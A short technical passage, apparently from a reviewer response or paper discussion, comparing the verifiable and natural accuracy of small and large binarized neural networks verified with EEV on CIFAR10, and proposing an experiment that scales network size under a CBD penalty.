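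The reviewer who criticized the accuracy suggested using larger BNNs, since EEV verifies so quickly. Comparing conv-small with conv-large gives a first indication of how much this helps. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, the larger network's verifiable accuracy is 4.4 points higher, but its natural accuracy is only 0.8 points higher. At 8/255, its verifiable accuracy is 3.6 points higher and its natural accuracy is 2.8 points lower. The larger network also needs CBD to be verified quickly, and CBD lowers its accuracy, which may offset some of the benefit of the extra neurons.

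A useful next experiment would be to train increasingly wide and deep BNNs on CIFAR10 and find the weakest CBD penalty that keeps each network's solving time below a fixed limit. If natural accuracy rose with size with these penalties, larger BNNs could recover some of the accuracy that EEV's networks lose.
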